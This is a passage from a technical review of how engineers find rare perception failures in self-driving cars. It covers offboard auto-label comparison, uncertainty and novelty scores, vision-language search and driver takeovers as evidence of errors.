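In *DetZero*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) improved tracking by running the tracker both forwards and backwards in time and merging the results. Their system scored 90.2 on the five relabelled sequences, compared with the human score of 86.5. They describe the human relabelling as based on single frames, which would have put people at a disadvantage, but Qi and colleagues say the labellers followed the dataset's usual protocol. DetZero's tracks were often incomplete. On the harder version of the benchmark, only 58% of vehicles and 52% of pedestrians had a single track that matched at least 80% of their boxes.

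In August 2026, Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm published *MotionSync*, a system that produces live and hindsight results from the same tracker. The tracker first runs using only past frames. When the sequence is over, a second pass smooths the tracks, deletes ghost objects and fills gaps, but only where the movement is physically possible. On KITTI, an older driving benchmark, the full system missed 578 cars, compared with 1,252 for the live tracker it builds on, with both using the same detections.

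This design is convenient for finding errors, because any difference between the two outputs must come from hindsight. But both outputs start from the same detections, and Ahuja and colleagues note that "refinement cannot manufacture detections it was not given". DetZero is still slightly ahead on Waymo's benchmark, where each system misses about 17% of objects. That figure includes objects whose boxes fit too poorly to count.

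### How Motional uses the comparison

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes a public dataset that Motional labelled with its own offboard system, which has three stages modelled on Waymo's. Motional launched its robotaxi service with Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026, according to the company's *Put to the Test*.

Motional searches new driving data for difficult scenes by comparing onboard and offboard detections. In its example, the onboard system loses track of a pedestrian who walks behind a tree. The offboard system detects the pedestrian before and after, and infers that they were there in between.

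Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) describes how software then computes hundreds of attributes for every object in a log, such as its type, speed, lane and distance from the car. The software also records whether the onboard system missed the object, so engineers can query the database for, say, all missed pedestrians near the car. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars encountered many pedestrians carrying surfboards, who had not appeared in its data from other cities.

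Motional's posts differ on how far to trust the auto-labels. In one, Motional uses them directly as training data wherever the two systems disagree. In another, it sends scenes with bad detections to human annotators and relies on auto-labels only where the software predicted an object's movement badly. The second approach is safer for unfamiliar objects, since the offboard system may have mislabelled them too.

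### From disagreements to a ranked list

To turn a comparison into a list of errors, software first matches onboard and offboard tracks by position and time. What remains unmatched, or matches badly, falls into several types:

| Disagreement | Apparent onboard error | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Offboard track with no onboard match | Missed object | The offboard system invented it |
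| Onboard track with no offboard match | Invented object | The offboard system missed it |
| Onboard track starts much later | Late detection | The object was hidden until then |
| Tracks match but types differ | Misclassification | The auto-label has the wrong type |

Most entries will have little effect on safety. A missed car parked in a side street matters less than a missed pedestrian ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) ranks errors by their consequences. It calculates the hardest braking needed to avoid a missed object, the speed the car would lose by reacting to a falsely detected one, and the steering needed to avoid a collision. On two public datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for concern.

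Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (22 mph) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The onboard system first detects the pedestrian at 15 m, but the offboard track begins at 60 m. The car takes 4.5 seconds to cover the 45 m in between, so at 10 frames per second the onboard system apparently missed the pedestrian in 45 frames.

If the car needs half a second to start braking, it travels another 5 m and has 10 m left to stop. The required deceleration is

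speed² ÷ (2 × remaining distance) = 10² ÷ 20 = 5 m/s²,

which is hard braking. Detection at 60 m would have left 55 m, and a gentle 0.9 m/s² would have been enough. At 15 metres per second, the late detection would require 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. This case belongs near the top of the list.

It isn't yet clear, however, that the onboard system could have done better. If a parked van hid the pedestrian until the car was 20 m away, the offboard track may extend back to 60 m only because the offboard detector used later frames. In that case, the onboard system was late by half a second, not 4.5 seconds. Engineers can check this by looking at the raw frames or by rerunning the offboard detector without the later frames.

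The track is also least reliable at a distance. Qi and colleagues tested their pipeline on vehicles in Kirkland, Washington, mostly in rain. Average precision was 91.9 within 30 m but 52.5 beyond 50 m.

If the error is real, engineers next look for its cause. Suppose the database shows that the onboard system detects 2% of all pedestrians late, but 12% of those carrying surfboards. The surfboard is a good candidate for the triggering condition. Engineers can calculate these rates because offboard software labels the objects the car detected correctly as well as those it missed. Calculating them requires complete logs rather than selected clips like Tesla's.

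The comparison can flag a pedestrian with a surfboard even if nobody had thought of surfboards, but a query cannot group such cases until somebody adds that attribute. Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, acknowledges that hand-written attributes can discard useful information and describes Motional's newer tool, Omnitag, which lets engineers search with a handful of examples instead. A case flagged by the comparison could supply the first example. Omnitag's method resembles Tesla's small classifiers, except that it searches logs on servers. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly compares a camera detector with a lidar detector, and uses each object's attributes to explain their disagreements.

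*Prediction Error Scenario Mining for Machine Learning Models* (2023), a US patent application, proposes checking whether a perception error caused a bad driving decision by rerunning the scene with auto-labels in place of the original perception output. If the planning error shrinks, perception probably contributed to it.

### Errors that both systems share

The comparison cannot reveal an object that both systems miss. An offboard system's overall accuracy does not show how often this happens, because that depends on whether the two systems tend to fail on the same objects.

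In a hypothetical example with a million pedestrians, the onboard system misses 10,000 and the offboard system misses 5,000. The offboard system also reports 5,000 nonexistent pedestrians that the onboard system does not.

| | Misses are independent | Onboard system also misses everyone the offboard system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 50 | 5,000 |
| Onboard misses found | 9,950 | 5,000 |
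| False entries in the list of misses | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hit rate | 99.5% | 50% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |

The second case is realistic because the two systems use data from the same sensors, often learn from the same labels, and may have similar designs. Qi and colleagues report that their offboard system missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, which are likely to be difficult for an onboard system too.

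Training a car's detector on auto-labels can increase the overlap between what the detector and the auto-labeller miss. Ma and colleagues found that DetZero's auto-labels included fewer pedestrians than human labels did, for instance at long range. They trained a smaller detector, of the kind a car might run, on these auto-labels. It scored 78.6 for pedestrians, slightly higher than the 77.5 of a detector trained on human labels, so the score did not reveal a problem. But a detector trained this way may learn to ignore distant pedestrians, and both systems would then miss the same people.

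Waymo now reviews its cars' driving with a system called the Critic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the cars drive each week and flags undesirable behaviour, and auto-labelling software then categorises the relevant data. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company adapts both from the same underlying model. Their different tasks and further training may make their errors less alike, but neither post reports how often they make the same mistake. Because the Critic evaluates driving, it can also miss perception errors that leave the driving unchanged, as can Tesla's comparison with the driver.

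Relabelling logs can't reveal an object that never appears in the recording, such as a child who stays behind a parked van until the car has passed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that reference data from a vehicle's own sensors can hardly include road users hidden from those sensors, and that finding them requires a viewpoint outside the vehicle. Using more of the car's own sensors does help when lidar returns too few points from an object that a camera recorded clearly.

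### Wrong auto-labels and rare objects

When the offboard system makes a mistake, the comparison can wrongly count it as an onboard error. Qi and colleagues' pipeline sometimes mislabelled car-shaped objects as cars. If the onboard system correctly reported no car, the comparison would list a missed vehicle. Filling gaps carries the same risk. When Ahuja and colleagues switched off their check for physically possible movement, the system filled more gaps, but some of the added boxes were wrong.

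Human review removes some of these false entries, but human labels have errors too. BigDATAwire's *Stanford Researchers Detail New Method for Error Detection in Perception Data* (2022) reports that over 70% of the validation scenes in one public driving dataset were missing at least one object box. Differences in labelling rules can also look like errors. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a Toyota Prius in Waymo's dataset whose label is 0.4 m wider than the car's factory width because it includes the mirrors.

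There is little direct evidence on how accurate auto-labels are for rare objects. Ma and colleagues report results by class on Waymo's test set, where average precision was about 92 for vehicles and pedestrians but 85.5 for cyclists. Those classes are broad. A person sitting on a kerb or wearing a feather costume counts as a pedestrian, so a system could fail on nearly all such people and still score well.

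*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examines whether an automatic quality filter in construction robotics disproportionately rejects annotations of people in certain poses. A simple audit was unreliable because the labels used to identify the poses were noisy, but other measurements supported the idea that it does. In driving data, a filter like this could remove the unusual poses that engineers most need to see.

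Objects outside the offboard system's list of classes are even harder to label. *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset for testing whether software can recognise unknown objects on the road, used a neural network to produce draft labels. The network could assign only the classes it had learned, so annotators had to search the camera images for unknown objects and mark them by hand.

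## Searching for rare scenes with uncertainty and novelty scores

Offboard comparison requires a second perception system, and its auto-labels are probably least reliable for rare objects. A less demanding method uses the perception model itself to score each object or frame, then sends the highest-scoring cases to people. It needs no labels for the new data and, unlike Tesla's small classifiers, doesn't require anyone to name a target first.

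An uncertainty score is high when the model has low confidence in its output. An out-of-distribution score, also called a novelty score, is high when the input is unlike the training data. The two often rise together, but a novel input can still get a low uncertainty score.

### How the scores work

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers, z₁ to z_K, into probabilities that add up to 1:

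pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

With three classes, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11. Three equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10.

Another uncertainty score uses an ensemble, which is several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. If N detectors give an object confidence scores s₁ to s_N with mean m, their disagreement is the variance

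v = [(s₁ − m)² + … + (s_N − m)²] ÷ N.

If five detectors give scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, the variance is 0.19. If all five give 0.5, the variance is zero, even though each score indicates uncertainty.

Novelty scores usually start from a list of numbers h in one of the model's intermediate layers, known as features. For each class c, engineers calculate the average list μ_c in the training data, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

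d = the smallest value, over all classes, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Dividing by the normal variation gives a departure more weight in a feature that usually varies little. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of ((16 − 10) ÷ 2)² = 9.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that estimates how densely the training data fill each region of feature space. It learns a reversible function that turns a feature list x into a list z with a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of x is then

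ln p(x) = ln p(z) + ln |det(dz/dx)|,

where the last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. The novelty score is −ln p(x), which is high where training examples are sparse.

### Confident errors on strange objects

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes a model trained only to distinguish cars from trucks. The model may confidently classify a picture of a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. A driving model could likewise label a mattress on the road as a car with 99% confidence. The entropy of that prediction would be close to zero, so a search for uncertain cases would miss the scene.

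Softmax confidence can even increase as an input becomes less like the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a softmax layer on its own does not become less confident far from that data. Suppose a two-class network's last layer is a weighted sum with no constant term. An input whose two class scores differ by 2 gets 88% confidence. Doubling all of its features doubles the difference to 4 and raises the confidence to 98%.

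An ensemble can help because its members may disagree where they had no training data. But they learn from the same examples and can all make the same confident mistake. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles do not solve the problem.

Uncertainty scores also flag ordinary things. A distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist has high entropy even when the training data include many such figures. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that entropy mixes ambiguity in the input with a lack of training data.

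Novelty scores can catch the mattress only if the network's features distinguish it from a car. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Their AUROC was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The network was not trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features varied with the kind of unfamiliar image, so engineers looking for an unknown condition cannot know which ones to keep.

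A method that scores boxes also can't score an object that the detector misses. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) points out that a model may entirely ignore an object unlike those in its training data, so the detector might draw no box around the mattress.

### Rare and hard vehicles in Waymo's data

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Waymo, compares uncertainty and novelty scores as ways of choosing what people should label. It focuses on unusual members of familiar classes, such as irregularly shaped vehicles or pedestrians in Halloween costumes.

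Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A detector fails on a rare object because it was trained on too few similar objects, so more examples should help. It fails on a hard object because the sensor data are ambiguous, as with a distant car that returns only a few lidar points. Labelling more examples of distant cars does little to resolve that ambiguity. They argue that ensemble disagreement flags both kinds of object.

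They trained a lidar detector on a random 10% of the Waymo Open Dataset's training sequences and withheld the labels for the rest. Each method then selected 1,268 of the remaining tracks, about 3%, and the team revealed the labels for those tracks to simulate human labelling. Software labelled everything else, and the team retrained the detector.

The ensemble method ranked objects by the variance among five detectors. A filtered version kept only objects less than 50 m away with more than 200 lidar points, which removed most hard cases. The flow method took the features inside each detected box, compressed them to ten numbers and ranked the objects by −ln p(x). A combined method added the same filter to the flow method.

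Vehicles over 7 m in their largest dimension served as a stand-in for rare objects.

| Selection method | Large vehicles among selected tracks | Average precision after retraining, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | 87.3 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% | 86.9 |
| Ensemble, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 88.6 |
| Flow density | 30.6% | 88.2 |
| Flow, hard objects removed | 31.9% | 90.4 (with better auto-labels) |

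Ensemble disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as random selection did, but the retrained detector was slightly worse overall. Even when the team used the withheld labels to pick tracks that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about, average precision was only 86.5.

On large vehicles alone, average precision was 35.5 after random selection and 48.3 after selection by flow density. It reached 57.1 when Waymo's offboard system also labeled the remaining tracks. The paper reports this as a 31% relative gain over the 43.6 from offboard auto-labels without any selected tracks. A detector trained on all the human labels scored 60.2.

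Someone could have listed large vehicles as a rare category in advance, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about finding unknown categories. Selecting the largest predicted boxes also improved detection of large vehicles, but overall precision was 86.5, lower than with random selection. The flow seems to have found other useful kinds of rare case. Its highest-ranked examples included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and some boxes that human labellers had drawn wrongly.

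The gains for pedestrians were smaller. Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on the 5% of pedestrians that the flow ranked as rarest, and it still failed on most of them. Average precision was 3.8 after random selection, 6.0 after their combined method and 11.1 with all the labels.

Removing hard objects makes sense when choosing training data, but it can discard triggering conditions. A pedestrian in dark clothing may return few lidar points, so the filter would drop that pedestrian. More labels might not fix the perception failure, but engineers would still need to know about it because they could add a sensor or lower the car's speed.

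### Why most flags are false

As with Tesla's classifiers, false alarms outnumber true finds when the target is rare. If a share r of frames contains the target, and the search flags a share h of those frames and a share f of all others, then

precision = hr ÷ [hr + f(1 − r)].

Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains the target, and the search flags 90% of target frames and 1% of the others. In 100,000 frames, it flags the target 0.9 times on average, along with about 1,000 other frames. Reviewers therefore check about 1,100 flagged frames for each target they find, which takes about three hours at ten seconds per frame.

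To make one flag in ten correct at the same hit rate, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1% of frames to about 0.008%. AUROC does not depend on how common the target is, so it doesn't measure this problem.

A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it also passes 90% of true cases and 1% of false ones, an average of 0.81 true cases and about ten false alarms remain per 100,000 frames, or one true case in 13 flags. The hit rate falls from 90% to 81%. Two scores computed from the same features would probably share many false alarms, so combining them would help much less.

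A novelty search has many possible targets, so more of its flags will show something unusual. But these scenes are often harmless, and perception may have handled them correctly, so reviewers still need evidence of an error, such as a disagreement between onboard perception and an offboard system.

### Searching with words and pictures

Recent work often uses vision-language models, which represent images and text as comparable lists of numbers. Engineers can type "person on crutches" and rank millions of frames by similarity to the phrase, or use example pictures as the query.

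*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combined 423,798 frames from 11 driving datasets. Annotators spent eight months searching every frame for 90 rare classes, such as a vehicle with a bicycle on its back. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 frames with public labels. Donkeys appear in nine, according to Mostipak's count in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a post from a company that sells software for exploring such data.

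The benchmark's main measure is mean average precision, which rewards a method for ranking relevant images near the top. The best method scored 14.27% with text queries and 8.31% with sets of five example images. A second measure is the share of a class's relevant images that appear in the first N results, where N is the number of relevant images in that class. With text queries, the best method's average was equivalent to finding about 18 of 100 relevant images in the first 100 results.

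Many wrong results were close in meaning to the query. Searches for medical staff returned medical vehicles, searches for cows returned road signs with cows on them, and searches for fog returned dirty windscreens. Small objects were especially difficult. One model scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects but 1.45% on the smallest third, which is worrying because a car needs to detect debris and animals from far away. Training that model on SearchAD's labels raised its overall score on text searches from 9.14% to 12.06%.

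Even with better retrieval, engineers would still have to know what to search for. Mostipak notes that even 90 classes are a fixed list, and recommends searching by similarity to an example because this needs no predefined label. But as with Motional's Omnitag, a person or an automated method must still find the first example.

Waymo's selection of difficult scenes has a similar limit. For its *WOD-E2E* dataset, the company searched logs covering millions of miles with hand-written rules and language models that can process images. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes 11 preset categories. One of them, foreign object debris, is broad enough to include animals and furniture, but the rules rely on auto-labels and would have difficulty finding an object that the offboard system missed.

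Other methods begin without a query. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a difficult case by its relation to the training data rather than by a list of examples. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) uses outlier detection to find unusual objects and a vision-language model to describe them, then selects scenes for labelling. In such a pipeline, the novelty score supplies the first example, and a query can then collect more.

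### Looking for what the known conditions do not explain

Engineers can check whether the conditions they already know about explain what happened in a scene, instead of checking whether the scene is unlike the training data. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis supported by the supplier Bosch, gives the details.

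The method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each effect. Experts in Adee's case study proposed that a lidar system would miss cars because of occlusion, reflections or truncation (a car partly outside the sensor's view). Adee filled in the tables from labelled data, mostly recorded on European highways.

For each object in a separate test set, the software looks up how probable the outcome was under the known conditions. For example, a missed car may be very surprising if it was in full view, but not if it was almost completely hidden. The object's p-value is the share of training records with outcomes at least as improbable. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene have p-values below 5%, the software flags the scene for the experts.

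The experts saw a possible new triggering condition in slightly more than half of the scenes flagged for missed cars. They attributed the others to chance. Their suggestions included traffic density, vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer, as well as errors in the labels. Adee then added some of the suggestions to the network, one at a time, and counted the flagged scenes again, since a useful addition should reduce their number.

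| Suggested condition | Change in scenes flagged for missed cars | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Driving context (highway or urban) | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | +29.0% | Rejected |

The context result was inconclusive because the data included 199,645 records from highways and only 863 from urban roads.

The experts' list left out traffic density, an ordinary factor, and including it changed the estimates. Traffic affects both how often cars are hidden and how often the lidar system misses them. In one area ahead and to the side of the vehicle, the estimated chance of missing a largely hidden car rose from 79% to 95% once Adee accounted for traffic. Under a safety limit of 80%, that increase would have changed the result from a pass to a fail.

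The method can point experts to a condition that has no label, which a search through existing attributes cannot do. But testing a suggested condition requires labels, and Adee tested only the suggestions that had them, so cars on trailers remained a hypothesis. Adee also assumes that a new condition has left traces in the data. If the reference labels omit an object, a failure to detect it is not counted as a missed detection, so the software cannot be used to find the cause.

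### Grouping failures and generating variants

Once engineers have a set of failures, they can look for what the failures have in common. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined groups of errors by a car detector and found, without having to search for airports, that one group came mainly from an airport. *GH-ESD* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, automates more of this work. A language model suggests possible causes, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model rates how well each object fits the description, and the software keeps the hypothesis if errors are more frequent among objects that fit better.

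On average, 7.3 of the ten highest-ranked objects belonged to the correct group, compared with 6.3 for the best earlier method. But experts had defined all the groups in the test, and Zhang and colleagues replaced predictions outside those groups with correct answers. So the result doesn't measure how well the method finds failures the experts had not identified.

Meteor, Mobileye's system for diagnosing rare failures, applies a similar idea to millions of hours of driving. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) justify this approach by how neural networks learn. Training normally reduces the average loss, a measure of error, across all examples. If a system always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic, and this scene has probability p, the failure adds only an amount of order p to the average.

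For example, if p is one in a million, the loss in that scene is 1 and the overall average is 0.01, then fixing the failure completely lowers the average to 0.009999. Training has little reason to prioritise it, though the car will fail every time it meets the scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose minimising the loss in the worst scenario instead:

largest value, over all scenarios s, of the average loss across variations of s.

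Averaging over variations keeps one mislabelled image from dominating the result. To approximate this objective, Meteor starts from failures on the training set and forms hypotheses about their causes. One was that the model needed to detect a head, torso and legs to recognise a person, so Meteor searched for scenes such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the model performs significantly worse than average on the retrieved scenes, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data. When real examples run out, a simulator called Genario generates more, with different obstacle shapes, lighting and weather, according to Mobileye.

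The argument about average loss is sound, but the worst-scenario objective ignores how often each scenario occurs, so a failure expected once in a trillion miles counts as much as one expected once in a million. A company with limited time would still have to weigh frequency and severity when deciding what to fix first.

Mobileye has not published Meteor's hit rate or precision. Meteor starts from a failure on labelled training data, so it can miss an object that the labels omit. It also excludes "black swan" events, which Mobileye considers essentially unrepeatable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their software can name. If a search finds no similar scenes, the failure may have been a one-off, or the retrieval model may have missed the other cases, as the models tested on SearchAD often did with small objects.

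## Driver takeovers as evidence of perception failure

Novelty scores and offboard comparisons rely on software to detect errors, and that software may fail in the same situations as the software it checks. A driver is a more independent observer. When a driver brakes for a fallen tree that no network recognises, the log records when it happened, even if the driver doesn't know what the software missed.

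Engineers can treat a driver takeover as a label meaning "perception may have failed here". The label is noisy because drivers take over for many other reasons and do not take over during many perception failures.

| | Driver takes over | Driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception failed** | The driver noticed the danger or the car's odd behaviour, or happened to take over for another reason | The driver was not looking, trusted the software or ran out of time; or the failure did no harm |
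| **Perception worked** | Caution, comfort, navigation, testing the system, a planning error, or a situation the system does not handle | Ordinary driving |

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 perception failures and 2,000 takeovers in a month, and 200 events are both. Precision is 200 ÷ 2,000, or 10%, and the hit rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. Reviewers who looked only at takeovers would discard nine out of ten and miss 800 of the failures.

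Precision is easier to estimate than the hit rate, because engineers can review a random sample of takeovers. To estimate the hit rate, they also have to look for failures in driving without takeovers. If the month's driving amounts to a million ten-second clips, a random sample of 10,000 clips without a takeover would contain only about eight failures.

### How often perception is the reason

Some of the most direct evidence comes from drivers who explained each intervention. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024) analysed the commutes of 17 people recruited within Porsche, whose cars had a Level 1 system that controlled speed while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note about the situation and the reason.

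The drivers covered 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes, counting changes to the set speed as well as takeovers. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions were due to personal preference, most often a wish to drive at a different speed on a straight road. Another 27.7% involved traffic situations, most of which the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights.

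Wrong information accounted for 12.3% of interventions. Wrong speed limits, which could have come from the map or from the camera that reads signs, made up 5.3 percentage points. The other 7.0 points were errors about the vehicle ahead. In nearly half of those, the system missed a vehicle. The rest mostly involved vehicles that the system kept following when they no longer mattered, or irrelevant ones such as a parked car. Interventions therefore had a precision of roughly 7% to 12% as a label for perception failure, depending on how many of the speed-limit errors came from the camera. A system that handles red lights would produce a different mix.

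Public datasets are larger but usually don't record why the driver took over. ADAS-TO consists of 20-second clips centred on the moment when driver assistance switched off. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that either drove the car or only kept a log while the factory system drove. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a version with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. In 60% of the clips, the driver turned, changed lanes or stopped for a traffic light or sign.

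Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers for signs of danger, such as hard braking or less than two seconds to a collision at current speeds, and labelled 749 by hand. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed a relevant vehicle that the log omitted, recorded late or recorded differently. These 97 cases are 13.0% of the labelled takeovers and 1.7% of those screened, but they did not label the milder cases for this mismatch.

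Even the 97 are not confirmed perception failures. The log doesn't show which vehicle a factory system had selected to follow, and Wang and Zhou do not attribute the mismatches to any particular sensor or piece of software. In another of their examples, the log did contain the vehicle ahead, but the factory system barely slowed until late, and the driver then braked sharply. Two standard car-following models, given the same data, would have slowed earlier, which suggests a problem with the system's response rather than with detection.

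The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has recorded more than 750,000 miles in cars with Level 2 systems for its Advanced Vehicle Technology study. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 739 takeovers from this study by eight drivers using Cadillac's Super Cruise and eight using Tesla's Autopilot. In 467 of them, the car's speed and steering changed little in the next ten seconds, which suggests that most takeovers were routine. According to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021), Super Cruise drivers in another MIT analysis regularly took control before leaving the highway, although Pnina Gershon, who led the analysis, had expected them to keep the system on until then.

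| Study | Drivers | Amount of driving | Events | Share linked to perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwager and colleagues | 17 | 4,334 km | 3,335 interventions | 7.0%, plus up to 5.3% from signs or maps |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 | 678 hours | 739 takeovers | Not assessed |
| Wang and Zhou | 364 | 2,585 drives | 16,446 takeovers | Possibly 13.0% of 749 critical cases |

### Assigning a cause

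When a takeover has no stated reason, analysts have to infer one from what happened around it, so the result depends on the time window they examine. Yang and colleagues looked at the ten seconds before and the minute after. About half of the Autopilot takeovers with marked braking came before an exit or a smaller road, which the car reached 15 seconds later on average. A clip that ends ten seconds after the takeover could easily miss the exit, and the braking might then look like a reaction to a hazard.

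The window also needs to start before the system switches off. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver acted before the switch-off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, but any perception error that prompted the takeover would have come earlier, because the driver needed time to react.

Automatic rules can remove many planned takeovers. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which released an earlier version of the dataset, separated planned from forced takeovers using signals such as indicators, steering and speed. The rules matched the majority verdict of four experts in 84.0% of 500 clips. Many of the mismatches were ambiguous, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic. People also disagree with each other. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets of labels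 agreed in 79.4% of them.

Companies can also ask drivers why they took over. Since late April 2026, Tesla has required drivers who intervene to choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or record a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. Voice notes had been optional since 2023. The prompt stays on the screen until the driver responds, and several drivers told Electrek that they tap an option at random to clear it.

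Honest answers would help engineers exclude takeovers made because of driver preference or route, but none of the four options distinguishes perception failures from planning failures, and the driver usually cannot tell which occurred.

Vision-language models can label far more clips than people can. Wang and colleagues used one to classify the causes of 285 critical takeovers. They gave it three video frames, from five, three and one seconds before the driver acted, along with measurements such as the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The model answered three times and combined its answers. It attributed 78.2% of the cases to traffic, such as a slow vehicle, 13.3% to poor infrastructure, such as faded lane lines, and 8.4% to adverse conditions, such as glare.

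These shares are weak evidence about perception. The team had selected clips in which the car was near a vehicle ahead or approaching it quickly, so traffic was bound to be a common answer. A label such as "glare" identifies a possible triggering condition but doesn't show that the software missed anything.

Wang and colleagues also did not report how accurate the labels were. They checked the model's answers against each other rather than against human labels, which would not catch a mistake the model made all three times. The model could also have inferred a slow vehicle from the measurements without using the images. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since the six open-source models it tested relied heavily on language patterns and made confident driving decisions even without an image.

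Another way to reduce the noise is to set the conditions for a takeover in advance. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes how to train a driving model on takeover data. An expert takes over whenever one of three conditions is met, and each takeover counts as a failure of the model. The resulting labels are much less noisy than those from customers' takeovers, but they can only capture failures that meet one of the three conditions.

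### Replaying the software

A takeover prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done next. They can estimate it by replaying the log in two steps.

After a takeover, engineers first run the recorded sensor data through the software version that was on the car and compare its detections with the video or with offboard labels. If the software detected the obstacle throughout, a planning error or a cautious driver probably caused the takeover. If it missed the obstacle, perception failed, whether or not a crash would have followed.

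Second, they let the software continue in simulation as if the driver had not acted. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary van. The driver brakes at 60 m, and in the replay the software first detects the van at 45 m. Without the driver, the car would have reached that point 0.75 seconds later and needed to brake at

20² ÷ (2 × 45) = 4.4 m/s².

The driver may therefore have prevented hard braking rather than a crash. But because the driver had already slowed the car, the software received more frames between 60 m and 45 m than it would have at full speed. Without the extra frames, it might have detected the van only at 25 m and needed to brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

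Steering causes a larger problem because the recorded video follows the driver's path, as in shadow mode. Engineers need a simulator like Tesla's to generate the view from the path the software would have taken. When Tesla replayed the case in which the car came too close to a person walking a dog, it used newer software, which tests a fix but doesn't establish why the original version came too close. Other road users may also have reacted to the driver, and a simulator can only estimate what they would have done otherwise.

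Outside researchers generally cannot replay a factory system because they don't have its software. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data do not show how events would have developed if the assistance had stayed on. They instead simulated how a typical human would have driven during the preceding second and compared the result with what the car did. A takeover became more likely the more the car's closing speed, relative to the gap ahead, exceeded the simulated human's. This measure added little to predictions based on speed and distance, raising AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765.

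### Which failures draw a takeover

A perception failure leads to a takeover only if the driver is looking, notices a problem, decides to act and does so in time. The hit rate is the product of four probabilities:

hit rate = P(looking) × P(noticing, if looking) × P(deciding to act, if noticing) × P(acting in time, if deciding).

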